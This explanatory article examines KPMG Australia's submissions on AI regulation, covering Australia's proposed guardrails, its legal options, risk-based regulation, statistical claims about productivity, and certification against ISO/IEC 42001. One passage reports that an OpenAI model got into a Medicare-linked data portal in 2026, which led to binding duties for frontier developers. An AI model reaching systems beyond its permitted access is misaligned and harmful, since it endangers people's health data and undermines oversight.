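# KPMG Australia's submissions to the Australian government on safe and responsible AI

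## KPMG Australia and the government's AI consultations, 2023 to 2026

KPMG Australia is an audit, tax and consulting partnership with close to 10,000 people. It is one of the country's "Big Four" accounting firms and the Australian member of a global network. In 2023 and 2024 it responded to public consultations on how the Australian government should regulate artificial intelligence. Both times the firm favoured stricter rules for high-risk uses and more independent checking of AI systems, a kind of work that audit firms sell. The government proposed rules of that type in September 2024 but left them out of its plans at the end of 2025. In November 2026 the government announced binding duties for a much smaller group, the companies that develop the most advanced models.

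### The firm and its roles

KPMG audits and advises organisations that would have to comply with any AI law, and its clients include governments. It also uses AI. On 12 July 2023, while the first consultation was open, it announced an agreement with Microsoft to bring AI into its back-office work and to consider using it for tax, audit and advisory work.

KPMG Australia's *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2023), the firm's response to the first consultation, described KPMG as "an early and active user of AI". Its 2024 submission, also titled *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, added that the firm was both a developer and a deployer. By then, those terms had a legal meaning. A developer builds an AI system, or adapts and combines existing models into one, while a deployer puts a system to use, for instance to provide a service. The government's 2024 proposals would have placed duties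 on both, so by KPMG's own description the rules could apply to it, at least where its own uses of AI counted as high-risk.

By 2024 KPMG Australia had an internal rulebook, the Trusted AI Framework, and was working towards certification against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. It now advertises that it was the first firm in the world to receive that certification from BSI, the British standards body.

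Before the two submissions, KPMG Australia had responded to official consultations between March 2020 and July 2022 on human rights and technology, a national AI action plan, data strategy and automated decision-making. Since 2020 it had partnered with university researchers on surveys of public trust in AI, which it used as evidence in its submissions.

### The 2023 discussion paper

In a consultation of this kind, a department publishes a paper with numbered questions, anyone may answer by the closing date, and officials weigh the answers when they advise ministers, who may disregard them. *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's notice for a later AI consultation, uses typical wording. It states that feedback will "help inform future decision making" and that officials will consider it alongside their own talks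 with selected parties. Hundreds of others were also answering the same questions as KPMG, so a match between what KPMG requested and what the government later did is weak evidence of influence.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened the first consultation on 1 June 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. The deadline was 26 July, later extended to 4 August. The discussion paper had 20 questions, most of them broad. The department asked whether its definition of AI was right (roughly, an engineered system that generates predictive output without explicit programming), which risks existing law did not cover, whether government and business needed different rules, whether any uses should be banned, and how to raise public trust. The closing questions were about a risk-based approach, in which duties grow stricter as the likely harm from a use grows, including whether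 it should be voluntary or compulsory and whether it should apply to developers, deployers or both.

The government received more than 500 submissions. In its interim response of January 2024, it concluded that existing laws did too little to prevent harm from high-risk AI, and that most low-risk uses should go ahead largely unhindered. It promised to consult on compulsory safeguards for high-risk settings and, in the meantime, to write a voluntary standard with industry.

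### The ten guardrails and the three legal options

Both documents appeared on 5 September 2024. The proposals paper, open for comment until 4 October, contained 16 questions about how to define high-risk AI, what duties should apply to it, and what kind of law should impose them.

Under the government's proposal, a system could count as high-risk because of its intended or foreseeable use, which an organisation would judge against principles such as the risk to a person's legal rights, health or safety. The government also proposed to treat highly capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models as high-risk in themselves, because nobody can list in advance everything they might do. People can use or adapt GPAI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, for many purposes. The government asked respondents whether the duties should cover all GPAI models.

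The paper called the duties mandatory guardrails. Developers and deployers of high-risk AI would have to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with internal governance and a strategy for complying with the law;
2. run a risk management process;
3. protect their systems and control the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and systems before use and monitor them afterwards;
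5. make sure that a human can oversee the system and intervene;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, interacts with them or generates content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge the use of AI or its results;
8. share information about data, models and systems along the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. carry out conformity assessments, formal checks that the organisation has met the other requirements.

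The first nine guardrails of the Voluntary AI Safety Standard are the same in substance as those in the mandatory version. The tenth is engagement with the people affected by an organisation's systems, instead of conformity assessment. The standard was advisory, applied at every level of risk and carried no penalties. Its resemblance to the mandatory version later made it look like a ready-made draft law. KPMG Australia's *AI regulation and productivity* (2025) argued against enacting it whole, on the grounds that it treated every AI tool and every size of business alike. By October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that advises business, had condensed the ten voluntary guardrails into six "essential practices" in its Guidance for AI Adoption.

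The government described three legal routes for the mandatory guardrails. The first was to adapt existing laws one by one, writing the guardrails into privacy law, consumer law, medical device rules and so on, and leave each regulator to enforce its own part. The second was framework legislation, which would define high-risk AI and the guardrails once and then amend existing laws to apply them. Existing regulators would still enforce the guardrails, which would apply only where the amended laws did. The third, which KPMG chose, was a new AI Act for the whole economy, with its own definitions and duties and possibly its own regulator.

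### The two submissions

KPMG's August 2023 submission contains 16 recommendations and is more than 50% longer than its October 2024 submission, which contains 14.

Four people signed KPMG Australia's 2023 submission: James Mabbott, who led the firm's KPMG Futures unit; Danielle Malone, for data and cloud; Richard Boele, the Chief Purpose Officer; and Veronica Scott, of the firm's legal arm. Much of the submission covered human rights, privacy and the definition of personal information, which fits that group. In seven of its 16 recommendations, KPMG Australia invited the government to "consider" something. Mabbott was the only one of the four to sign again in 2024, alongside John Munnelly, the Chief Digital Officer, and Kelly Henney, who led privacy and data protection.

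The two submissions differ partly because the department asked different questions. In 2023 it asked whether to regulate and on what principles, and a respondent could reasonably answer with a list of things to look into. In 2024 it had a draft list of ten guardrails, so KPMG Australia took positions on individual points, including whether to add an eleventh for the safe decommissioning of systems. The firmer tone of the second submission does not by itself show that KPMG Australia changed its views.

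### From guardrails to a plan without them

In November 2024 the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence backed the most ambitious of the three options, recommending dedicated, whole-of-economy legislation for high-risk uses of AI. The government did not introduce a bill before the May 2025 election. After the election, Tim Ayres replaced Ed Husic, who had run both consultations, as industry minister.

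In June 2025, KPMG made a submission to the Productivity Commission's inquiry on data and digital technology. The Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic reform, estimated in its interim report that August that AI could add $116 billion to Australia's output over a decade. According to Particle.news' *Australia Seeks Feedback on Productivity Commission's AI Recommendations*, it wanted the mandatory guardrails postponed until reviews had found specific gaps in existing laws. The 2024 proposals paper had treated such gaps as already evident. The Commission's final report followed in December 2025.

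By then ministers had settled their own position. They released the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) on 2 December and described it as "a starting point". Its chapter on safety, which the department also published separately as *Keep Australians safe*, commits the government to building on existing laws as "the foundation" for dealing with AI risks. Existing regulators would keep handling harms in their own fields. A new AI Safety Institute would test models and advise those regulators, and businesses would receive voluntary guidance.

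That chapter does not mention the mandatory guardrails, even to reject them, and the government promised that it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. *AI rules built for the Top End*, by the law firm Sparke Helmore, nonetheless described the government as "stepping back" from the mandatory standards of September 2024. In practice the plan came closest to the first legal option, adapting existing laws one at a time, but it lacked the common list of duties that option was meant to include.

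The Australian Government (2026) confirmed the position on 1 April, when it finally responded to the Senate committee. It answered the recommendation for a dedicated law together with six others from the same report, repeating that existing laws would remain the foundation. It had given the AI Safety Institute $29.8 million over four years, and it stated that the institute "will not be a regulator".

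### 2026: data centres, then frontier developers

In July 2026 the government returned to the idea of new legislation, this time mostly for large data centres. On 15 July Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI that they expected to put into law early in 2027. The standards would require data centre operators to underwrite their own new power supply, pay the full cost of connecting to the grid and use water efficiently. The ministers also promised strong copyright protection for Australian artists and media. The same day the government set up an Office of AI, which is to design the standards and steer them into law, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*.

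A week later ministers listed five safety priorities: a digital duty of care, a second round of privacy reform, AI safety at work, consumer risks such as surveillance pricing, and a framework for automated decisions by government (Fraser, 2026). Each belongs to an existing field of law or policy, consistent with the December plan's approach. In August both houses of Parliament set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. Webb, Newcomb and colleagues (2026) told business clients in *From patchwork to playbook* that the committee's recommendations could shape how Australia regulates AI for years.

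The next public consultation ran from 18 September to 9 October 2026. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026) sought views on energy, water, local communities, skills, and the conditions under which companies might train AI models in Australia. These subjects are quite different from those of KPMG's two submissions, and it is unclear whether the firm responded.

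A security breach changed the government's course on binding AI rules. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not alert the government until September. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), it used a generic email inbox that staff checked once a day. The government ordered a rapid review. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of its recommendations and announced new legislation for frontier AI companies, with a regulator to enforce it. The standards he outlined require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls through development and deployment, and report incidents rapidly, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White's *Australia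 rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* also lists risk assessments and continuing disclosure of each company's safety framework. Companies that fail to comply would face significant penalties. The government had set no date for introducing the bill, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

### Whom the two sets of duties bind

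Both schemes include risk assessment and testing, and independent evaluation partly resembles the tenth guardrail on the 2024 list. The schemes differ far more in whom they bind than in content.

The 2024 guardrails would have applied to developers and deployers of high-risk uses of AI in any industry, and to general-purpose models. A bank that bought a system to score loan applicants, or an employer that used one to sift job applications, could have been covered as a deployer. The November 2026 duties apply to frontier AI companies, which, according to EconoTimes, the government defines as developers of the most technologically advanced models. That wording sets no measurable threshold, but it plainly excludes the bank and the employer, which remain under privacy, consumer, anti-discrimination and workplace law, as they were before 2023. It also excludes most developers, including those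 that build specialised high-risk systems from less advanced models. Of the groups in the 2024 proposals, only the makers of the most capable general-purpose models clearly fall under the new duties.

As developers and deployers of AI, KPMG and many of its clients could have had to meet the 2024 guardrails for any high-risk uses. The frontier duties would not apply to the firm or an ordinary client unless one of them started to build leading-edge models. In its two submissions and its 2025 paper, which all predate the November announcement, KPMG asked for a law covering the wider group.

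## Risk-based regulation and the case for an AI Act

In both submissions, KPMG supported risk-based regulation, with stricter duties for more harmful uses. This approach does not specify whose harm counts, or whether regulators should judge an AI tool itself or how people use it.

### Harm to people, judged by use

KPMG Australia wrote in 2023 that a risk-based approach should focus first on potential harm to people. It acknowledged environmental and other effects but mostly set them aside. An organisation would begin an AI project with a human rights risk assessment, which would set the level of oversight. It would also need controls to avoid causing harm and a remedy for anyone it did harm. KPMG listed employment, education, healthcare, banking and insurance as settings where the risks to people might be high.

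KPMG Australia wanted the law to be technology neutral, with duties that depend on how people use a tool. It reasoned that the same technology can help in one setting and do harm in another, and that rules about uses would work better as technology changes.

In 2024 KPMG Australia gave the example of an AI tool that may be low-risk when used to make a training video and high-risk when used in a political campaign. Suppose the tool generates lifelike footage of people talking. When an employer uses it to make a video about lifting boxes safely, the audience is small and a manager can correct any mistake. But if a campaign uses it to show an opponent saying something they never said, thousands of voters might see the video days before an election, too late for a correction to reach them all. A law that regulated the tool regardless of its use would have to treat both cases alike, so it would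 either burden the employer for little benefit or leave the campaign's use unregulated. Regulating by use could allow the government to impose the ten guardrails on the campaign only.

A risk test based on use is harder to apply to a tool's developer than to the organisations that deploy it, because the developer sells the same product to different customers and may not know what they plan to do with it. The government proposed to consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones, but almost any use of a versatile tool is foreseeable. KPMG wanted organisations to reassess the risk for each new use, which suits deployers better than developers.

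### What would count as high risk

KPMG backed the government's plan to define high-risk AI by principles and asked for a list of examples to show how the principles work in practice. The list would be explicitly non-exhaustive, so that new uses could still count as high-risk.

The Australian Information Industry Association, which represents technology companies, found the same principles too vague. Its *Submission on Proposals for Mandatory Guardrails for High-Risk AI Settings* (2024) objected that it was unclear whether a use had to meet one principle or several to count as high-risk. The association wanted a much higher threshold, a clear and imminent threat of harm. KPMG's list of examples would help with typical cases but would not settle whether meeting one principle was enough.

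Several of KPMG's additions would have widened the definition. It suggested a new principle for systems that process sensitive information, such as a person's race, religious beliefs or trade union membership, because it was concerned about intrusion on privacy without express consent. But this principle depends on the type of data and not on how it is used, so it would apply to software that manages a union's mailing list even if the mailings were harmless.

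The firm also asked the government to consider how risks interact. A tool that makes convincing fake videos might not seem high-risk on its own, but it could do far more damage when combined with political polarisation and civil unrest. This is plausible, but it complicates a legal test, because a use could become high-risk when the political climate changes, even if the system doesn't. Companies are badly placed to judge that. KPMG proposed a comprehensive review of the risk environment.

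KPMG wanted the principles to refer to culturally informed consultation with First Nations people and to their free, prior and informed consent, a standard in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. The harms it listed included biased data, the use of cultural knowledge without permission, and damage by data storage facilities to Aboriginal land, water and heritage sites. A test based on how people use a system would miss the damage to these sites, land and water, because it comes from the facilities themselves.

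Both submissions proposed testing imported AI against Australian human rights and data protection law. This could conflict with KPMG's request for rules consistent with those overseas, unless the tests followed an international accreditation scheme, as the firm suggested "where practical". KPMG also wanted the government to review the framework at least every two to three years. That is a slow cycle for AI, though the firm also wanted Australia to adopt significant changes in international rules as soon as practical.

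### Bans and facial recognition

In both 2023 and 2024, KPMG wrote that Australia should ban certain uses of AI because they may undermine democracy and human rights. It pointed to the EU's AI Act rather than drawing up its own list. In 2023 its examples from the draft Act were manipulative techniques that cause harm, public social credit systems and, with exceptions, biometric identification for law enforcement. Its 2024 summary of the final Act also included building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, inferring emotions at work or in education, sorting people by biometric data, and predicting crime from personal traits. The 2024 submission added the argument that Australia should match overseas bans so that it did not become a haven for companies wanting to do what other countries prohibit.

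In 2023, KPMG Australia suggested a milder alternative to a legal moratorium on facial recognition, under which organisations would seek approval or a licence for each proposed use from an AI regulator or commissioner. This fits the use-by-use approach, since unlocking a phone and scanning every customer in a shop carry very different risks. It would also require much more work from the regulator, which would have to decide every application, whereas a moratorium would stop all covered uses until Parliament had settled the rules. Elsewhere in the same submission, KPMG gave the commissioner a supporting role, helping regulators, government and business to apply the law, so licensing would have been a considerable extra power. The firm's 2024 recommendations do not include the proposal.

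The Human Technology Institute, a centre at the University of Technology Sydney, also preferred to classify facial recognition by how it is used, and had drafted a model law to do so. Its *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2024) recommended that a minister have the power to prohibit particular systems that restrict human rights without justification. KPMG Australia describes itself as an "Anchor Partner" of the institute, so their views are not wholly independent.

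### General-purpose AI

KPMG's preference for judging AI by its uses is hard to reconcile with its answers on general-purpose AI (GPAI). Asked whether the guardrails should cover all GPAI models, KPMG Australia replied that they should apply "to these models" because of their reach, and exempted none. The government then asked how to identify high-risk GPAI models, and KPMG recommended mirroring the EU's indicators. But if the guardrails cover every GPAI model, indicators of high risk aren't needed to decide which models they apply to.

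The most concrete of those indicators is training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model. That number is fixed before anyone uses the model, so it is the same whether a customer makes a training video or a fake political speech. The AIIA criticised the threshold for conflating computing power with risk, and predicted that technical progress would soon make it obsolete. It also opposed treating all GPAI as high-risk, citing customer service chatbots and small language models in non-critical roles.

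KPMG's positions can reasonably be reconciled. A general-purpose model has no single use to assess, so a law could judge the developer by the model's capabilities and the deployer by how it uses the model. Training compute would then serve as a rough early sign of capability. The government's proposal had a similar two-part structure, and KPMG advised against technology-based regulation only "in most cases". But the firm did not make this argument, and its list of EU indicators suggests that it had not fully considered the issue. One entry merely restates the idea of risk-based regulation. Another consists of duties, such as record-keeping and human oversight, that follow once a model counts as high-risk, so they cannot help determine whether a model is high-risk.

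KPMG also referred the government to "Section 110" of the EU Act for a list of systemic risks, including major accidents and disruption to critical sectors. It appears to have meant Recital 110. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that explain an EU law's purpose and come before the articles, which contain the binding rules. The passage usefully describes what could go wrong, but Australian drafters could not have copied it as a legal test.

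The Human Technology Institute told the government that it had no concluded view on GPAI.

### From existing laws to a new Act

In 2023 KPMG Australia recommended that any AI rules build on existing privacy, discrimination and consumer law, and that the government consider what extra powers and resources existing regulators would need. It also supported a federal AI commissioner, which the Australian Human Rights Commission had proposed in 2021. But the firm thought existing laws were inadequate on algorithmic bias and called for specific legislation on it. It also wanted a lead regulator to develop and enforce AI law.

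In the same submission, KPMG wrote that industries driven by profit "are not successful in regulating themselves" and warned that self-regulation might not be enough. It also suggested that government and industry explore a code of conduct "that supports self-regulation". These positions are compatible if the code supplements binding rules. KPMG wrote that effective self-regulation first requires agreement on regulatory goals, but it did not specify which duties belonged in the code and which in law.

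By October 2024 KPMG Australia had come to support the third of the government's legal options, a new AI Act for the whole economy, closely aligned with the EU's. It wrote that it had previously favoured a framework-based approach, but that "given the fast and significant advancements in technology" a specific Act might be more appropriate and would give industry the confidence to invest.

This explanation is weak, because rapid change was also part of KPMG's reason in 2023 for tying rules to uses and keeping them technology neutral, and in 2024 it still credited the second option, framework legislation, with flexibility and adaptability. Its other arguments for an Act were better. Framework legislation could leave gaps between existing regimes, because each regulator would keep its current scope and powers. Organisations also faced many confusing guidelines and toolkits from different governments,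 which one statute might simplify. Finally, the EU's Act, still a proposal when KPMG wrote in 2023, had since become law. Australian businesses with European clients or data would have to comply with it anyway, and a similar Australian law would save them from learning two systems.

That last argument is strongest for large companies that trade with Europe, which probably include many of KPMG's clients. For a business with only Australian customers, an EU-style Act would only add new duties. KPMG accepted that a new Act could duplicate existing obligations and asked the government to limit the overlap.

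The AIIA rejected the same option as too heavy-handed. It argued that a single prescriptive law would quickly become outdated and could override reforms already under way in privacy and criminal law. It preferred a narrow version of the second option, based on principles and outcomes, with the detail left to technical standards. KPMG and the AIIA disagreed on this even though they had published a report together in March 2023, which KPMG's first submission cited as a source for the doubts about self-regulation.

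The Human Technology Institute took no position on whether the government had the right overall mix of AI-specific and general laws. If the government went ahead, the institute thought either the second or the third option could work with careful drafting. It put more weight on enforcement, proposing that a regulator oversee the guardrails and that people who already had grounds to sue could use a breach to support their case. KPMG's submission contains much less on enforcement, beyond the call for a lead regulator. For a stand-alone Act, the institute preferred Canada's draft law to the EU's because Canada's was simpler. These are only two of the other responses, but they show that an organisation could support binding rules for high-risk AI without wanting an EU-style Act.

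### The position in 2025

KPMG put more emphasis on the drawbacks of regulation in its June 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission. According to its later summary, the firm asked for frameworks on fairness, transparency and accountability, warned that overly strict rules could hinder productivity, and stressed AI training and public trust.

In its August 2025 paper on AI regulation and productivity, KPMG Australia still called AI-specific regulation "warranted and timely", particularly for high-risk uses, and wanted principles to define those uses. The paper's conclusion does not repeat the request for a new economy-wide Act. KPMG opposed enacting the whole Voluntary AI Safety Standard. Its reasons included the cost to small firms, the burdens placed on users of AI tools instead of providers, and the paperwork for businesses that only buy off-the-shelf products.

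This objection is consistent with KPMG's support in 2024 for the mandatory guardrails, which, unlike the standard, were limited to high-risk AI. But it is unclear how strongly KPMG objected. In the summary it wrote that adopting the standard in full "would not be appropriate", and in the body only that the step "should be carefully considered". KPMG also asked for proportionate rules "especially for high-risk applications" in the summary but "particularly for low-risk applications" in the body, so it is unclear what relief it wanted for small businesses.

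### Testing the "Goldilocks point"

The main new material in the 2025 paper is a statistical analysis. *Designing AI regulation to drive innovation, trust and productivity* (2025), KPMG's web page introducing the paper, describes a "Goldilocks point" between too much and too little regulation, but the analysis does not show that such a point exists.

KPMG's economists used OECD scores that measure how far a country's regulation restricts competition in the markets for goods and services. The scores run from 0, the most open, to 6, and cover areas such as state ownership, price controls, licensing and trade barriers. The economists compared changes in the scores of 25 OECD countries over five-year intervals between 1998 and 2023 with each country's growth in labour productivity, or output per hour worked.

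They found that a one-point increase in the score was associated with annual productivity growth 1.76 percentage points lower. One point is a large change, given a median score of 1.58, and changes in regulation accounted for only about 12% of the variation in growth. The result held in several checks, including one that used a different measure of productivity and one that excluded the most extreme observations.

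KPMG Australia then split the sample at the median score:

| Group | Coefficient | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly regulated | -1.29 | 0.465 |
| Heavily regulated | -1.90 | 0.688 |

From this the firm concluded that heavily regulated countries gain more from relaxing their rules. But the standard errors, which measure how much each estimate would typically vary by chance, are large compared with the gap between the two groups. Using the unrounded coefficients:

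- Difference: 1.904 − 1.292 = 0.612
- Standard error of the difference: √(0.465² + 0.688²) ≈ 0.830
- Ratio: 0.612 / 0.830 ≈ 0.74

The ratio would have to reach about 1.96 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If regulation had the same effect in both groups, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about 46% of the time. The formula assumes that the two estimates are independent, but their correlation would have to be above 0.9 for the gap to be significant.

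Even a significant gap would not show which level of regulation is best. For a middle level to be "just right", tighter rules would have to raise productivity growth where regulation is light and lower it where regulation is heavy. KPMG found a negative relation between regulation and productivity growth in both groups. Taken at face value, its results imply that less regulation is always better for productivity. KPMG also noted that its sample showed no sign of under-regulation, one of the two extremes it wanted to avoid.

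A balance could still exist if other benefits of regulation, such as less harm or more public trust, outweighed some lost output. KPMG argued for those benefits in the text, but its equation measures only productivity, so the case for regulating high-risk AI must rely on other evidence.

The scores also do not measure AI rules, as KPMG Australia acknowledged, because AI regulation was too recent to provide enough years of data. KPMG noted that the OECD had revised its method in 2018, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable, but it reported similar results when it left out the later years. As a closer substitute for a measure of AI regulation, it used a separate OECD score for digital markets. A one-point increase in that score was associated with productivity growth 0.20 percentage points lower between 2018 and 2023. KPMG advised caution because the period was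 short, and it found no conclusive effect on total factor productivity, a broader measure of efficiency.

The paper reports the 0.20 figure as significant at the 1% level, with an adjusted R-squared of 0.02, so the score explains almost none of the variation in growth. With one observation for each of 25 countries, these two results are inconsistent under the standard formula. An adjusted R-squared that low implies a t-statistic of about 1.2, but significance at the 1% level requires about 2.8. KPMG may have used a different sample or method for this estimate, but the paper does not give enough detail to tell.

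The digital-markets score covers competition policy, such as merger guidance, fair trading on large platforms and access to data. The OECD keeps this score out of its economy-wide index because the field is new and the indicator may need revision (*PMR Sector indicators*, 2024). KPMG argued that its finding was more credible because the two scores tend to move together, but they could do so even if only one of them were related to productivity.

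KPMG may also have read the digital-markets score backwards, since it treated a higher score as tighter regulation. The OECD gives lower scores to policies that are friendlier to competition, including rules that keep large platforms open to rivals, so a country that adopted such rules would probably see its score fall. According to the OECD working paper *Competition, regulation, and growth in a digitized world* (2023), academics and policymakers largely agree that digital markets need such rules, and that productivity and innovation would suffer without them. If KPMG did read the score backwards, its negative coefficient would be weak evidence for regulating digital markets.

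## Assurance, certification and independent audit

In both submissions, KPMG asked for more assurance, meaning checks that give other people grounds to believe that an AI system, or an organisation's management of AI, meets stated requirements. The term covers several activities that reveal quite different things, and KPMG did not always make clear which one it meant.

### Four kinds of check

Suppose a software company trains a tool on the CVs of people whom employers have hired, and a retailer buys it to rank job applicants. If those employers rarely hired people with long gaps in their work history, the tool may give a lower rank to applicants who took years off to raise children.

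| Check | What it would cover | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal impact assessment | Staff at the retailer or the developer consider who could lose out, how badly, and which safeguards to add | Bias that nobody thought to look for, or that staff play down because they want the project to go ahead |
| Independent audit | An outsider tests the tool against agreed criteria, for example with pairs of CVs that differ only in a career break | Anything outside the criteria, and later changes to the tool |
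| Certification of a management system | A certifier examines how a company runs its AI work, including who is responsible and how it assesses risk | Whether this particular tool ranks applicants fairly |
| Conformity assessment | The developer, an outside body or a regulator checks the tool against legal requirements, such as those on testing and human oversight | Harms that the law does not address, and careless use by the retailer |

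The terms overlap in practice. The IEC, which co-publishes ISO/IEC 42001, classes certification of an AI management system as a conformity assessment (IEC, 2025), while the Australian proposals used "conformity assessment" to mean checking a high-risk system against the guardrails. KPMG also wrote of suppliers "accredited to" ISO/IEC 42001. Strictly, a company obtains certification, and accreditation is a check on the body that certifies it.

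### The 2023 requests

KPMG Australia raised all four kinds of check in 2023, including a human rights risk assessment at the start of each project. Where organisations already assessed privacy, cyber security or workplace safety, the firm preferred to revise those assessments rather than add new ones.

KPMG suggested that the government consider requiring an independent audit before AI is deployed in settings the submission lists as possibly high-risk, such as employment and banking. It noted that some US jurisdictions already did this for employment. The audit requirement was the most demanding of KPMG's assurance proposals, but it appears only in the body of the submission. The numbered recommendations mention auditing once, in a list of measures that might raise public trust.

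The auditor would check each system for "consistency with core principles", such as fairness and transparency. An auditor can measure how often the retailer's tool shortlists applicants with and without career breaks, but somebody has to decide how large a gap is unfair. KPMG wanted regulators to turn the principles into practical assessment tools but did not propose any thresholds.

KPMG Australia also recommended a certification regime for responsible AI under a recognised standards body's scheme. It did not specify whether organisations or individual systems would be certified. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard against which organisations can be certified, came out four months later. The firm was more tentative about conformity assessment, writing that it would be "worth considering" whether the EU's approach suited Australia.

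The proposal to test imported AI against Australian law could have covered a large part of the market. KPMG expected Australia to be a net importer of AI because foreign technology companies already owned most of the commercial AI systems in use there. But testers need access, and a foreign developer may not give it. KPMG Australia (2026) later reported the same problem in a system card, a scored summary of one AI system. It could not test data integrity because it had no access to the third-party model's data.

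### Guardrail 10 and the EU's rules

Guardrail 10 would have required an organisation to complete a conformity assessment before putting a high-risk system on the market, and to repeat it periodically and after retraining the system or making any other change that significantly affected compliance. The assessor would have relied on the records and the accountability process that other guardrails required, and an organisation that passed would have received a certificate to show the public. The government left open whether the developer, a third party or a public body would carry out the assessment. It thought the answer might change over time, depending on who had the expertise.

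KPMG Australia supported the guardrail, citing survey evidence that assurance increases trust, but said the guardrail would need an effective assessment framework for the results to be "meaningful". The firm did not describe such a framework or say what assessors should test, what qualifications they should have, or what should happen to those who are careless.

KPMG listed the government's three options for who should carry out the assessments but did not choose one. It then wrote that the EU AI Act "requires conformity assessments to be conducted by a notified body", an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for the purpose. This is wrong for most high-risk uses. Under Article 43 of the Act as adopted in 2024, developers of systems for employment, education, credit scoring and most other listed uses assess their own systems. Biometric systems are the main exception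 among the listed uses, but even their developers can avoid outside assessment by fully applying the EU's official technical standards. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the existing checks for those products, which often involve an outside body. KPMG's footnote cited Article 31, which sets requirements for notified bodies but does not specify when a developer needs one.

Under the EU procedure, the software company reviews its own quality system and technical documents for the hiring tool, signs a declaration and starts selling. A regulator can later hold the company to that declaration, but no outsider has to examine the tool first. Under the rule as KPMG described it, an independent assessor would examine the tool before any retailer could buy it. This would cost more, take longer and depend on having enough qualified assessors, but it would give someone with no stake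 in the sale a chance to find the career-break problem.

The error matters because KPMG wanted Australia to align closely with the EU. A government that relied on the firm's description could have required outside assessment of every high-risk system, thinking it was matching Europe when its rule was much stricter. That rule would also have created a lot of work for assessors. Nothing suggests that KPMG misdescribed the Act on purpose, and officials had already listed self-assessment as an option.

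The EU's high-risk rules have yet to take effect. Stand-alone systems originally had to comply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

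One reason for the delay was to give companies the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. This supports KPMG's point that a duty to assess needs a working framework. But the delay weakens KPMG Australia's October 2024 claim that many Australian businesses with European ties were "already required to comply" with the Act, because the high-risk duties will not apply to a hiring tool until more than three years later. It also means Australia cannot yet learn from Europe how well compulsory assessment of such tools works.

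### Decommissioning

KPMG Australia asked the government to consider adding a guardrail on the safe decommissioning of high-risk systems. It wanted guidance on how to turn a system off, including how to remove its data. It warned, without giving an example, that a badly handled shutdown could harm users, including vulnerable people.

A retailer that stops using an AI hiring tool might still hold thousands of CVs, which it should delete to protect applicants' privacy. But an applicant whom the tool recently ranked poorly may need those records to challenge the result. A duty to plan for shutdown would make the retailer decide in advance what to keep and for how long. It is less clear that this duty needs its own guardrail, because the government already wanted organisations to manage risks across a system's whole life and could have added retirement to that requirement.

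### ISO/IEC 42001 and government purchasing

KPMG also proposed that governments require or favour suppliers with a certification such as ISO/IEC 42001 when they buy AI. The firm suggested this partly as an interim measure until a formal assessment framework existed. Governments could adopt it quickly because they can change their purchasing rules without waiting for an AI Act.

To meet the standard, an organisation has to set up an AI management system and keep improving it. This includes managing risks, assessing the impact of AI systems, controlling them from design to retirement and overseeing suppliers. DQS, which certifies organisations against the standard, describes a two-stage audit followed by periodic surveillance.

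A company can pass that audit and still sell a bad model. The hiring software company might have a sound procedure for assessing impacts, follow it, record that the tool disadvantages people with career breaks, and decide that the risk is acceptable. The certifier could correctly conclude that the management system meets the standard, but this would not make the tool fairer. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes a standard for organisational practices from a law, like the EU's, that targets individual systems. BSI, which certified KPMG Australia, tells customers that the standard "does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation".

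KPMG's system card shows that checking a single system can reveal faults that a certificate for the supplier's management system would not. Besides the missing data, the assessors found occasional hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and no automated fail-safe, both of which a buyer would want to know about. The certificate is still useful, because good management makes it more likely that somebody finds and fixes such faults.

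At the top of its public register of AI tools, KPMG Australia correctly states that the firm holds ISO42001:2023 certification. Further down, it describes seven of the 12 tools, including the chatbot KymChat, as "a certified ISO42001:2023 AI solution". A government buyer who read only the KymChat entry could easily think that the chatbot itself was certified.

The proposal was also awkwardly timed. BSI (2024) announced its first certification under the standard, KPMG Australia's, on 16 October 2024, less than two weeks after the consultation closed. The process was so new that BSI had to bring in an auditor from overseas, according to techpartner.news' *KPMG Australia becomes world's first to achieve ISO AI certification* (2024). Requiring certification at that point would have shut out nearly every supplier, and even a preference for certified suppliers, though milder, could have benefited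 only a handful of companies.

There were also no international rules specific to certifiers until July 2025, when ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006. Certifiers had previously worked under a general standard for auditing management systems. The new standard adds requirements for those who audit AI management, covering their competence, conflicts of interest and the time an audit should take. Quinn (2025) reported that the aim was to avoid a "wild west" of unchecked vendors. That November, more than a year after certifying KPMG Australia, BSI announced that the UK's national accreditation body had accredited it (it also held a Dutch accreditation), according to ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025).

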